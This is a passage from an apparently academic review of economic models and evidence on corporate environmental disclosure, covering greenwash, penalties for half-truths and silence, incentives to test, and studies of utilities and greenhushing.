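The model also helps with a disagreement among researchers. Patten (2002) and Cho and Patten (2007) found that companies with worse toxic emissions relative to their sales disclosed more environmental information. Clarkson and colleagues (2008), who also measured toxic emissions, found that cleaner companies disclosed more.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a better reputation has two opposite effects on disclosure. A company with a better reputation is more likely to have only successes to report, and it reports them. But if it ends up with a mixed record, it is more likely to say nothing. Without a penalty, only the first effect exists, so better companies always disclose more. In the worked example with no penalty, 1,000 companies make 600 disclosures on average if their reputation is 0.6, 700 if it is 0.7, 800 if it is 0.8 and 900 if it is 0.9.

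When the penalty is high enough to eliminate greenwash, companies with a reputation of 0.6 make 720 disclosures, because those with mixed records now disclose everything. Companies with a reputation of 0.7 make only 595, because those with mixed records disclose nothing. The number then rises to 720 for a reputation of 0.8 and 855 for 0.9. A researcher who compared reputations of 0.6 and 0.7 would conclude that better companies disclose less, but one who compared 0.7 and 0.9 would conclude that they disclose more.

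Lyon and Maxwell conclude that researchers should not expect a simple relationship between performance and disclosure, and should measure how much activist pressure each company faces. This is good advice, but the model is harder to refute because it can accommodate either a positive or a negative relationship. Companies with mixed records provide a sharper test. Among these, the model predicts that a company with a worse reputation discloses at least as much as a better-regarded company whose managers are equally well informed.

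*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) also predicts that companies with strong records will hold back, but for a different reason. In its model, firms are either well run or badly run, and investors start with some belief about which. Publicity costs money and makes scrutiny more likely, and well-run firms are more likely to come through scrutiny looking good.

Suppose that well-run firms pass scrutiny 80% of the time and badly run ones 40% of the time. If investors initially give a firm a 50% chance of being well run, passing raises this to 67% and failing lowers it to 25%. A well-run firm therefore gains a worthwhile amount, ending up at 58% on average. If investors start at 90%, passing raises this only to 95% and failing lowers it to 75%. A well-run firm then ends up at 91% on average, so it has hardly any reason to pay for publicity. Publicity therefore rises at first with investors'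 initial confidence in a firm, then falls.

The paper attributes the decline in disclosure to fear of criticism, but in its formula scrutiny improves a well-run firm's reputation on average, whatever investors believed beforehand. Well-regarded firms disclose less because they have little left to prove, so the gain doesn't cover the cost of publicity. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm with a mixed record does have reason to fear criticism, because it has something to hide.

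### Better monitoring inside the firm

Lyon and Maxwell interpret an increase in θ as a company adopting an environmental management system, a set of procedures for measuring its environmental impact and taking it into account in everyday decisions. The best-known standard for these systems is ISO 14001. Investors who know that a company has such a system are less willing to believe that its managers don't know how an activity turned out.

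When θ is 0.5 and η is 0.6, a company with a reputation of 0.8 says nothing about a mixed record. If θ increases to 0.9, an unmentioned activity is worth only 0.29, so silence is worth 0.57 and full disclosure is worth 1. About 81% of companies with mixed records then disclose fully and the other 19% greenwash. At θ = 0.99, more than 98% disclose fully. Lyon and Maxwell prove that as θ approaches 1, companies with mixed records move towards full disclosure whatever their reputation, as in the unraveling argument. They conclude that monitoring and activism complement each other, since an activist is less likely to frighten a well-informed company into silence.

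Companies in the model have no reason to adopt such a system, however. Before any outcomes are known, a company with a reputation of 0.8 is worth 1.6 whatever its θ, because investors price companies correctly on average. Once outcomes are known, a manager who learns of a failure would rather not have the system, since it takes away the excuse that he didn't know. A manager who learns only of successes can prove them without it.

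Lyon and Maxwell leave expected penalties out of this comparison, and including them makes monitoring slightly less attractive. In the example, the company pays no penalties when θ is 0.5 because it never greenwashes. When θ is 0.9, it has a mixed record more often and sometimes greenwashes, so its expected penalty from activists is about 0.03. This is less than 2% of its value, but it adds to the cost of the system.

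The model leaves out the benefits a company gets from knowing about its own factories, such as staying within the law. Delmas (2000) found that, despite such benefits, many American companies declined to adopt ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, because they wanted to limit public access to information about their environmental performance. Lyon and Maxwell's argument gives governments a reason to encourage such systems even if the systems do nothing to reduce pollution. When Lyon and Maxwell wrote, federal and state programs in the United States already offered companies financial and regulatory incentives to adopt them.

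The argument holds only if the systems inform managers. Montgomery, Lyon and Barg (2023), in *No End in Sight*, a review of research on greenwash, describe several studies in which companies used ISO 14001 certification largely as a symbol and made few reductions in emissions. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, such a certificate could do harm by convincing investors that managers knew more than they did. Investors would then mistake ignorance for concealment and undervalue the companies that really had nothing to report.

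### How far the assumptions hold

Lyon and Maxwell assume that companies can't make false or unverifiable claims. They acknowledge that this excludes image advertising, such as BP's green flower logo, but argue that their model still covers plenty of material, including annual reports, sustainability reports and factual advertisements. Their evidence doesn't fit the assumption perfectly, since some of the claims that Terrachoice examined were false.

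Montgomery and colleagues, including Lyon, write that they had not anticipated how common "futurewashing", or making unsupported promises of future action, would become. By June 2022, 702 of the world's largest listed companies had set net zero targets, and 65% of these targets failed to meet minimum reporting standards. A promise to reach net zero by 2050 can't be checked against anything the company knows today, so an auditor has no hidden failure to find. In the model's terms, α is close to zero for such promises. A company that worries about being caught in a half-truth could therefore replace facts with promises, which companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model can't do.

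Lyon and Maxwell chose two activities because that is the smallest number that allows partial disclosure. Most of the reasoning would still hold with more activities, but the penalty might deter less. A company that hides five failures can gain up to five times as much as a company that hides one. A penalty that stops a small company from greenwashing might therefore not stop a large one, unless the activist's campaign does more damage when there is more to expose.

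The model also gives the two activities equal weight. It would count Royal Caribbean's three ships as one success and its other 23 as one failure, although the 23 matter far more. Lyon and Maxwell suggest extending the model to activities that differ in cost, impact and chance of success. This would let researchers study companies that choose easy projects with little environmental value because they make good publicity.

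The model treats companies' projects as fixed, so activists can affect what companies say but not what they do. Lyon and Maxwell point out that other models of disclosure make the same assumption, and they leave the choice of projects to later work. Brendel's evidence suggests that the assumption matters. Companies accused of misleading climate claims later reduced the emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, relative to their size, and companies facing other allegations improved their environmental and social policies. Campaigns may therefore do more good than the model implies, though the companies that improved may be the ones activists found easiest to influence.

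Montgomery and colleagues cite research in which the possibility of greenwash leads dirty companies to invest more in green projects, because they can exploit the results, and clean companies to invest less.

In the model, all investors see the same report and interpret it correctly. Montgomery and colleagues propose a broader picture in which some people believe whatever a company says and others believe only what they have checked. If the two groups rarely talk to each other, the company can greenwash the trusting group while giving the skeptical group a fuller account. An activist would then need to reach the trusting group for the penalty to work.

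Lyon and Maxwell's activist follows a rule of investigating every suspicious report, without considering whether this serves any purpose. They defend this assumption by saying that economists have no agreed theory of what activists want. Some economists assume that activists try to do as much environmental good as possible, others give them narrower goals, and Baron (2003) argued that some activists don't behave as rational actors at all. Lyon and Maxwell chose instead to model what activists seem to do.

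An activist who wanted as much disclosure as possible would leave companies with good reputations alone and concentrate on the dirty ones. King and McDonnell think activists who need publicity choose reputable companies because attacks on them attract attention. In the model, such companies go silent under pressure. *The Value of NGO Activism* finds that campaigns against misleading claims mainly target large, visible companies in consumer-facing industries and in oil and gas. Oil companies are probably on the brown side of Lyon and Maxwell's line, where pressure leads to openness, and some of the consumer brands are probably on the green side.

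Complete deterrence would also be hard to sustain if activists weighed the cost of investigating against the results. If the penalty is so high that nobody greenwashes, activists find nothing when they investigate. An activist with a limited budget would then investigate less, α would fall, and greenwash would become worthwhile again.

*The activist does not punish silence.* In the model, a silent company loses only what investors take off its share price. Lyon and Maxwell again defend their assumption by pointing to real activists, many of whom attack greenwashers but leave companies with worse records alone. They contrast their activist with those in Baron and Diermeier (2007) and Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan (2003), who punish companies for bad social outcomes.

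Their result about greener companies depends on this assumption. When η is 0.6, the company with a reputation of 0.8 prefers silence to telling all by 0.27. An expected penalty for silence of more than 0.27 would reverse that preference. But the activist would then have to punish silence, and at that reputation most silent companies are not hiding a failure.

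## Punishing silence, and the incentive not to test

The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model punishes only half-truths. Outside the model, campaigners may boycott a dangerous activity, a court may fine a firm for a false claim, and a regulator may fine one for withholding information the law required it to report. Firms avoid each penalty differently, and some of their responses leave the audience knowing less.

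### Penalties for bad results

*A Theory of Environmental Risk Disclosure* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan, 2001) models a firm that knows whether its activity is safe and a campaign group that can approve or boycott it. The group objects to danger, whether or not the firm concealed it. The firm chooses the accuracy of its report to the group, meaning the probability that the report correctly indicates whether the activity is safe. A report with 50% accuracy is uninformative and costs nothing, and more accurate reports cost more.

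Safe and dangerous firms alike give a group that leans towards approval a report no more informative than a coin toss, while a group that leans towards a boycott gets more information. Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan suggest that a government could therefore require better reports or simply make the public more doubtful.

Suppose approval is worth 10 to a safe firm and 5 to a dangerous one, and the group is slightly inclined to boycott but can study reports cheaply. A report with 75% accuracy costs 5. If a safe firm buys one, the group can conclude that the firm is safe, because a dangerous firm would spend its whole gain on copying it. The safe firm is left with 5. But it could instead buy a report with 56% accuracy for 0.3, which a dangerous firm would copy. The group would then study the report and approve the safe firm 56% of the time, leaving the firm with an average of 5.3 after costs.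 The safe firm therefore prefers the less accurate report, and the group makes many mistakes.

Now suppose a dangerous firm expects to pay a penalty of 1 when the harm comes to light. Approval is then worth only 4 to it, so a safe firm can distinguish itself with a report that costs 4 and has 72% accuracy. The safe firm keeps 6 and no longer wants the vague report. The penalty improves disclosure without anyone having to find out what the dangerous firm knew. If danger is more profitable than safety, the penalty has to be larger, because safe firms can't outspend dangerous ones until approval is worth less to dangerous firms than to safe ones.

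### Penalties for false claims

A fine for false claims needs simpler evidence than a fine for silence, since the authority only has to compare the claim with the facts. But it leaves firms free to say less, or to say things that nobody can check yet. Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023), in *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions*, found that after a company was sued over its environmental disclosures, its peers gave more forward-looking and less historical environmental information in their conference calls.

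In *Regulating Product Communication*, a model of false advertising by competing firms, low fines are always worse than no fines, and high fines help only if truthful disclosure is fairly cheap. Firms with good products and firms with bad ones can both end up worse off. So a government that fines firms for lying should also consider how much it costs an honest firm to prove its claims.

A penalty for half-truths requires harder evidence, since the auditor has to show what the firm knew when it spoke.

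### Penalties for silence

A mandatory disclosure law removes the option of staying silent, which better-regarded companies choose in Lyon and Maxwell's model when activists press them. In the 2006 working paper version of their article, Lyon and Maxwell conclude that such a law could work better than auditing by activists, but that the penalties it needs may be too large to be politically acceptable. They suggest that full disclosure may require a mix of mandatory rules, activist audits and environmental management systems.

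Suppose that, in their game, a company has a reputation of 0.8, a success is worth $10 million more than a failure, and the chance of being caught is one in ten. A campaign that costs the company $53 million would be enough to stop half-truths, but getting it to admit two failures would take a much larger penalty. If every informed company obeyed the law, investors would assume a silent company was ignorant and credit it with 1.6 successes, worth $16 million more than two failures. The fine would therefore have to be at least $160 million, eight times the most that two successes could add to the company's value.

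A state can lower this figure by catching more offenders. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that governments, unlike private auditors, can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal sanctions.

#### When damages make silence more attractive

Smaller penalties for silence can backfire. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if someone later finds that he withheld an estimate of the asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of detection, made the seller disclose less often.

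Suppose, as in Dye's older model, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and three sellers in four know theirs. Without damages, informed sellers with quality below 0.33 stay silent, and a product of undisclosed quality sells for 0.33. Now suppose buyers can sue, and that expected damages, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out, are half of what the buyer overpaid. Buyers will pay more for a product of undisclosed quality because it comes with a possible claim against the seller. Its price rises to 0.39, and informed sellers with quality between 0.33 and 0.39 stop disclosing.

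The damages don't lead any seller to disclose, because a seller who keeps half of an overpayment still gains from it. A seller with a quality of 0.2 gets 0.39, expects to pay back about 0.1, and keeps 0.29. Concealment becomes unprofitable only when the expected damages exceed the overpayment. If buyers detect one case in ten, the damages would have to be more than ten times what they overpaid. Dye (2015), in a draft of the same article, notes that investors in securities cases usually recover only part of their loss.

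The result depends on who receives the money and how the law calculates it. If the state kept the damages, buyers would not pay extra for the right to claim them, and the threshold would stay at 0.33. A flat fine paid to the state would lead more sellers to disclose. If a concealing seller expected to pay 0.1 however much he had gained, only informed sellers below 0.24 would stay silent. Making all informed sellers disclose would take an expected fine of 0.5.

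| What the penalty targets | Predicted response | What the auditor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Bad results | Safe firms find it easier to set themselves apart; a trusting audience still learns nothing | That the activity was harmful |
| False claims | Fewer checkable claims, more promises or silence | That the claim was untrue |
| Half-truths | Firms with weak reputations tell all; firms with strong ones say nothing | What the firm knew when it spoke |
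| Silence by a firm that knew | More disclosure if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from hiding, but less testing | That the firm had the information |

### Why a duty to disclose discourages testing

A firm that knows nothing can't break a duty to disclose what it knows. Suppose a product's quality is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the firm can find out which by paying k for a test that nobody else can see.

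If disclosure is voluntary and the audience expects the firm to test, the audience values a silent firm at 0, because a firm with a good result would have shown it. An untested firm therefore gets 0. A firm that tests has an equal chance of getting 1 or 0, an average of 0.5, so it tests if k is below 0.5.

If the law requires firms to disclose any result they have, and they obey, a firm that discloses nothing must be untested and is worth 0.5. If it tests, it gets either 1 or 0, which also averages 0.5, so it won't test if the testing cost k is positive.

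When disclosure is voluntary, a firm's decision to test can depend on whether the audience expects it to. Georgiadis shows that the gain from testing is the chance of a good result times the difference between the price of a proven good product and the price of silence. If the audience doesn't expect the firm to test, it pays 0.5 for silence, and the gain is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. A firm whose test costs less than 0.25 will run it whatever the audience expects. If the test costs 0.3, the firm tests only when the audience expects it to.

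Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984; revised version published 1985) studies the case where the test is free. In the example, a silent firm then has no excuse under voluntary disclosure, so the unraveling argument applies to testing as well as to results. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm gains nothing on average even from a free test, and a firm that dislikes risk would rather not test.

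In a working paper summarized by the Nottingham School of Economics, Dahm, González and Porteiro model an agency that spends money to find out whether a firm withheld information, and fines the firm if it did. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also leads firms to search for less information.

### When less testing is a loss

In the example with qualities of 0 and 1, the public loses nothing when testing stops. The test only determines which firms get the high price, so the money spent on it is wasted. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, calls information like these test results "mere foreknowledge" and distinguishes it from information that can raise the value of what is sold. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too strong an incentive to acquire either kind, and that requiring them to disclose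 is desirable.

A duty to disclose can work even when the information is useful. Suppose a buyer who knows a product is good can use it better and gets 1.4 from it instead of 1. Under the duty, a tested product sells for 0.7 on average and an untested one for 0.5, so the firm tests if the cost k is below 0.2. That threshold equals the value of the information, since half of all products gain 0.4. If disclosure were voluntary and buyers expected the firm to test, they would pay nothing for a product when the firm stayed silent, so the firm would pay up to 0.7 for the same test.

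This result requires the seller to collect the whole benefit of the information. Polinsky and Shavell examine product risks, where buyers keep some of that benefit. Suppose 100 buyers value a product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the product costs nothing to make. It is equally likely to do each user no harm or $60 of harm. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from what they will pay, and the firm sets the price that earns it the most.

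| Harm that buyers expect | Price | Units sold | Firm's profit | Buyers' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| $30 (nobody has tested) | $35 | 35 | $1,225 | $613 |
| $60 | $20 | 20 | $400 | $200 |

If the product's risk becomes known, the firm's average profit is $1,450, $225 more than if nobody knows it. Buyers gain about $112 on average, because more of them buy the safe version and fewer buy the harmful one. The information is worth about $337 in all, so a $300 test is worth running. But a firm with a duty to disclose won't run it, because its own profit would rise by only $225 before paying for the test.

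With voluntary disclosure, the firm gains at least $637 from the test, since it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. It runs the $300 test, and buyers learn the truth because they treat silence as a sign of harm. But the firm would also run a test that cost $600, which is more than the information is worth, and then the duty to disclose would be the better rule. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

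In their model, the cost of testing also differs between firms, so some never test and those with bad results can pass as untested. Buyers then buy too much from firms that are hiding a danger and may buy too little from firms that haven't tested.

#### Making the firm pay for harm

Strict liability avoids the choice between the two rules by making a firm compensate anyone its product harms, however careful it was. Buyers in the example no longer need to know the risk. A firm that knows the harm is $60 has to cover that cost, so it charges $80 and sells 20 units, just as if buyers had been told. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are then equivalent. Strict liability doesn't fix the shortage of testing, though, because the firm still gains only $225 from the test and won't pay $300 for it.

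A negligence rule makes firms pay only if they took too little care. Firms therefore take the required care, never have to pay, and have the same reasons to conceal or avoid information as before.

Strict liability can also make users less careful. A patient might avoid a side effect by taking a drug with food, but has less reason to do so if the maker pays for every injury. Polinsky and Shavell would deny compensation to careless users. The firm would then want to publish even unfavorable information about its product, because it would otherwise pay for injuries that better-informed users would avoid.

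#### Firms that already suspect bad news

Shavell's argument for a duty to disclose also assumes that the seller knows no more than the buyer before testing. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop this assumption. Their example is a homeowner who, after ten years in the house, suspects there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out.

Suppose a house with sound foundations is worth 1 more than one without, and buyers think the chance that the foundations are sound is 0.5 while the owner thinks it is 0.3. If she must disclose any survey, she expects one to lower her price by 0.2, even if it is free. Buyers who understand this will pay less for unsurveyed houses, so owners who expect good results will pay for surveys to distinguish themselves from her. The duty to disclose therefore leads owners to survey the houses that need it least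 and leave those that need repairs unexamined.

If disclosure is voluntary, a seller has a reason to have her house surveyed, but she would keep a bad result to herself. However, a buyer can ask whether she had a survey done and what it found. If the law makes her answer truthfully, disclosure becomes mandatory whenever a buyer asks. Bar-Gill and Porat conclude that a right to silence has to include a right to lie in answer to that question.

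One proposed compromise requires the seller to disclose what she knows once the contract is signed. This gives sellers more reason to test than a duty to disclose before the sale would, and the new owner still learns about a water problem in time to fix it. The rule suits facts that a buyer can act on later, but it doesn't help a buyer who would not have bought the house had he known. For the rule to work, the contract must not let the buyer cancel over what the seller discloses.

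### Requiring tests, or making them visible

If firms avoid tests because they would have to publish the results, a government can require the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could perfectly control what firms find out. Some existing rules require both testing and disclosure. Dranove and Jin describe how car makers in the United States must measure fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency.

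But a regulator can require only the tests it thinks of. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but need not test them with a heavier one or test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test it for longer or test whether the smoke is poisonous. A regulator that doesn't know what a test costs may also require too many tests. In the product example, requiring the $600 test would waste about $263 per product.

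Another option is to let the audience see whether a firm has tested, even if the firm withholds the result. Concealment then fails, because a firm that has tested and shows nothing must have had a bad result. In the example with qualities of 0 and 1, however, the audience also knows which firms are untested and pays 0.5 for them, so a firm gains nothing by testing, just as under a duty to disclose. Visible testing does make that duty easier to enforce, because the auditor no longer has to prove that the firm had a result.

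Firms may also choose undemanding tests. *Test Design* finds that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. This would also reduce spending on testing.

Competitors can test a firm's products instead, and they have a motive to do it well, because proof of a violation can get a rival's product blocked from sale. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, find that a regulator's own tests crowd out tests by competitors and can weaken firms' efforts to comply. In industries with a moderate number of rivals that each have a strong brand and high quality, they recommend that the regulator test only to verify evidence from competitors. This method works only for products that rivals can buy and take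 apart, and it won't reveal what a firm's internal records show.

### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyzed a different incentive, a reduced fine for offenders who come forward. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and inspectors catch one violator in five, so a violator expects to pay 20. If violators can confess and pay slightly less than 20, they will confess. The deterrent is almost unchanged, and inspectors no longer have to investigate firms that report themselves.

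This discount isn't enough to make a firm look for violations it doesn't know about. Suppose a firm has an even chance of being in violation and can find out by paying 2 for an internal audit. Without the audit, it expects to pay 10 in fines. If it audits and confesses for 20 when it finds a violation, it expects to pay 12, including the audit. The firm will audit only if confession costs less than 16. But at that price, a firm that breaks the rules on purpose also pays less than before.

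The discount also works only if the law punishes violations whether or not the firm knew of them. If the law punishes only the concealment of known facts, a firm that never tests has nothing to report and faces no fine for the discount to reduce.

The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, addresses part of this problem by rewarding companies for looking for violations as well as for reporting them. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the entire portion of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offense. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets a 75% reduction in that portion. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeat offenses and those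 that caused serious harm.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether companies that reported themselves were also policing themselves, and found that they later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. This suggests that regulators, who had meanwhile shifted inspections and other enforcement away from these companies, were justified in trusting them. The study is weaker evidence that the discount caused the improvement, since companies chose whether to report, and those already putting their affairs in order may have been the most likely to do so.

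The same researchers had found in an earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures or had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. The effect of a discount for confessing likewise depends on enforcement. If inspectors caught only one violator in twenty, the firm whose audit costs 2 would expect to pay 2.50 by remaining ignorant, and it would not audit itself unless confessing cost less than 1.

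## Do firms say less when scrutiny rises? Evidence from environmental and financial reporting

Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that companies tell fewer half-truths as the expected penalty rises, and that those with mixed records then disclose everything or nothing, depending on their reputation. Testing this requires a record of each company's actual performance that doesn't depend on what the company chose to report, and such a record exists for American electric utilities.

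### What utilities reported and what they burned

From 1994, companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary registry at the US Department of Energy. The loose rules let a utility report on the whole company or on single projects, and measure its cuts against a past year or a hypothetical baseline. Utilities also had to tell a federal regulator how much fuel they burned, on a form certified by a company officer and an outside accountant. Power plants had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, so the fuel figures give a good estimate of what they emitted.

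Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, found that utilities in the registry, as a group, reported cuts while their emissions rose. The emissions of utilities that stayed out fell. About 60% of participants had rising emissions, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*. Joining had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed.

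The reports may have been accurate about individual projects. A utility could improve one plant and report the drop in emissions while burning more coal elsewhere, the kind of half-truth Lyon and Maxwell describe. But the utilities that stayed out were more likely to be shrinking, so their falling emissions don't show that they tried harder to cut them.

Pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join the registry. Kim and Lyon suggest that the groups saw it as greenwash. If so, scrutiny deterred half-truths, as the model predicts, and led some utilities with falling emissions to report nothing to the registry.

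Compulsory reporting seems to have had more effect than the registry. Since 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, and it publishes the figures. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* compares power plants that had to report with those that did not, before and after the rule, and finds that the requirement cut emission rates by 7%. Large plants may also have responded differently from small ones to cheap natural gas in those years, which would account for some of the estimated cut.

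### Does scrutiny reduce half-truths?

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, is the broadest study of selective disclosure, covering 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates which pollutants and resources matter for each company and how much damage each one does. They measured selective disclosure as the share of these indicators that a company discloses, minus the share of its total damage that the disclosed ones account for. In their example, a railroad disclosed 22 of 27 indicators, or 81%, but these covered only 51% of its damage. Its score of 0.30 suggests that it left out its most damaging indicators.

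Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, a little under half a standard deviation of that score. The difference was larger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in those with stronger civil liberties. Across all companies, the number of environmental groups had no significant effect. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a summary for sociologists, Marquis and colleagues conclude that more damaging companies have more to gain from greenwash but that scrutiny has the stronger effect.

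*When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012), an earlier version of the research, separated companies that are prominent in general from those that are exposed on environmental issues. General prominence made companies less selective in what they disclosed only where campaigners and citizens could scrutinize them.

This supports the prediction that auditing deters half-truths, but the measure can't show what companies do instead, because a company scores zero whether it discloses everything or nothing. Marquis and colleagues got nearly the same results when they left out the companies that disclosed nothing, so dirtier companies were less selective even among those that reported something. But this doesn't show how many companies disclosed nothing because of scrutiny.

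The measure may also give some polluters too favorable a score. A cement maker's damage comes mostly from greenhouse gases, so if it reports only those, it gets a low score despite omitting most indicators. The analysis adjusts for differences between industries, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Companies with shares listed on a foreign exchange averaged −0.11, and the others averaged −0.05. Both averages are below zero, so the typical company disclosed a slightly larger share of its damage than of its indicators, and greenwash of this kind was not the norm.

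*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) examines 228,912 transcripts of conference calls held between 2002 and 2019 by American companies that the Environmental Protection Agency monitors. It counts words associated with vague or evasive speech in the 20-word window around each environmental term. Companies with more toxic releases relative to their sales used more of this language, and the link was stronger at profitable companies and at those with more institutional investors. For a while, evasive companies had higher share returns, more money from green funds and better environmental ratings, but some of these gains faded as better information came out.

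The two studies are compatible if scrutiny mainly affects what outsiders can check. Marquis and colleagues looked at published quantities, while an evasive answer on a call contains little that an auditor could prove wrong. However, managers of polluting companies also face harder questions, and an awkward answer isn't always an attempt to mislead.

In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, Kim and Cheng (2024) find support for another reason why poor performers disclose bad news, which is that the information matters financially. They use data on American companies listed on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange. If financial importance drives disclosure, a heavily polluting company may report its pollution because it affects profits, whether or not activists are watching.

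### Disclosure in dirty industries

Lyon and Maxwell expect companies with poor reputations to disclose more under pressure. They cite companies' answers to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends large companies a questionnaire about climate change on behalf of investors. Reid and Toffel (*Responding to Public and Private Politics*, 2008) found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies if shareholders had filed resolutions on the subject against them or against others in their industry. The threat of state regulation had a similar effect, even when the regulation targeted a different industry.

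A shareholder resolution of this kind demands information, so a company can be penalized for ignoring it. The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model penalizes half-truths but leaves silent companies alone. Reid and Toffel's results are therefore better evidence that penalties for silence lead companies to disclose, which nearly any theory would predict, than that penalties for half-truths do. Shareholders may also have chosen companies that they expected to give in.

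Hsueh studied the world's 500 largest companies from 2011 to 2015 to see how they responded to a change they did not choose. During that period, President Obama announced executive actions on climate change that made American regulation more likely. Companies based in the United States then became more likely to answer the questionnaire and disclosed more, relative to companies elsewhere, but they may have been catching up with foreign companies anyway.

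Climate disclosures are not necessarily informative. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* finds evidence that total emissions rose at S&P 500 companies that had adopted carbon management practices without third-party audits of their disclosures. Companies in consumer industries disclosed at high rates whatever their emissions, which the study calls "cheap talk". By one measure of emissions intensity, though, companies that disclosed became more efficient.

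The other standard case is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in March 1989. Patten's *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill* (1992) found that other oil companies disclosed more about the environment in their annual reports after the spill. These companies had reason to worry about new regulation. Shares in 25 other oil companies did unusually well in the three weeks after the spill because oil prices rose, but Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, found signs that the threat of regulation had limited the gains for some of them, including those that discussed Alaskan operations in their financial reports.

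Companies outside the oil industry also disclosed more. *Environmental disclosures in annual reports and 10Ks* covers 234 companies from 1986 to 1991, in 12 industries with a potentially serious environmental impact, and finds that disclosure in annual reports increased significantly after 1989. Oil refining was among the three industries with the best disclosures. The oil companies may therefore have been responding partly to a general rise in public interest, to which the spill itself contributed.

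The pattern recurred after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Wallace reports that environmental disclosure increased afterwards. Share prices fell at companies that drilled offshore in American waters, but less at those that had already disclosed more about the environment. Investors may have read thin disclosure as bad news, or the companies that disclosed more may have been better prepared for new rules.

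These studies all find that firms in polluting industries disclose more under pressure, but they can't show that firms in a cleaner industry would have disclosed less under the same pressure.

### Companies that understate their achievements

Some utilities in the energy department's registry reported smaller emissions cuts than they had made, which Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, call "brownwash". They studied 54 participants from 1995 to 2003, using 396 company-year observations, and measured the gap between reported and actual cuts as a share of the reported cut. The average gap was an overstatement of only 2.5%, and the most common values were close to zero, but many utilities overstated their cuts and many others understated them.

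Growing utilities tended to exaggerate their emissions cuts. Kim and Lyon argue that this is because a utility needs permits to expand, and a green reputation helps it get them. Utilities tended to understate their cuts in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition, where they could no longer count on regulators to guarantee their returns, and did so more when profits were low. Investors may see spending on emissions cuts as a waste, and Kim and Lyon cite research in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary cuts.

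Scrutiny reduced both exaggeration and understatement. Kim and Lyon estimate that one extra percentage point of growth was associated with 63.2% more exaggeration in a state with no Sierra Club members, but only 22.6% more in a state with average membership of this environmental group, about 1.7 people per thousand. The evidence on understatement is weaker because the estimates vary so much. A $1 billion fall in profits was associated with 15.7% more understatement in one version of the analysis, and with 133.4% more in another that accounted for Sierra Club membership and assumed it was average.

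These utilities understated their efforts for a different reason from the companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model. They feared shareholders who disliked green spending, so their audience disagreed about which news was good. In the model, more scrutiny from activists leads well-regarded companies to hide their successes, but in Kim and Lyon's data it made understatement rarer, if it had any effect. Some of the understatement may also have been carelessness, since a utility had little to gain by entering every small project in a voluntary registry.

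#### Political pressure in the United States

American companies have had another reason to stay quiet since 2024, as politicians and state governments have turned against environmental, social and governance (ESG) policies. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* (2025) reports that a communications manager at a company with a large fleet of electric vehicles refused to let a journalist profile it, saying, "We don't want a target on our backs."

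Bochkay, Sellhorn and Weiß analyzed a large sample of the annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. In *Staying under the radar*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Bochkay reports that mentions of "ESG", "net zero" and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) fell sharply from 2024. Companies wrote more about talent development, supply-chain resilience and the energy transition instead, which means they still covered many of the same subjects under other names. Formal use of a leading set of sustainability reporting standards declined in the United States after 2023 but kept growing elsewhere, which suggests that American politics caused the decline.

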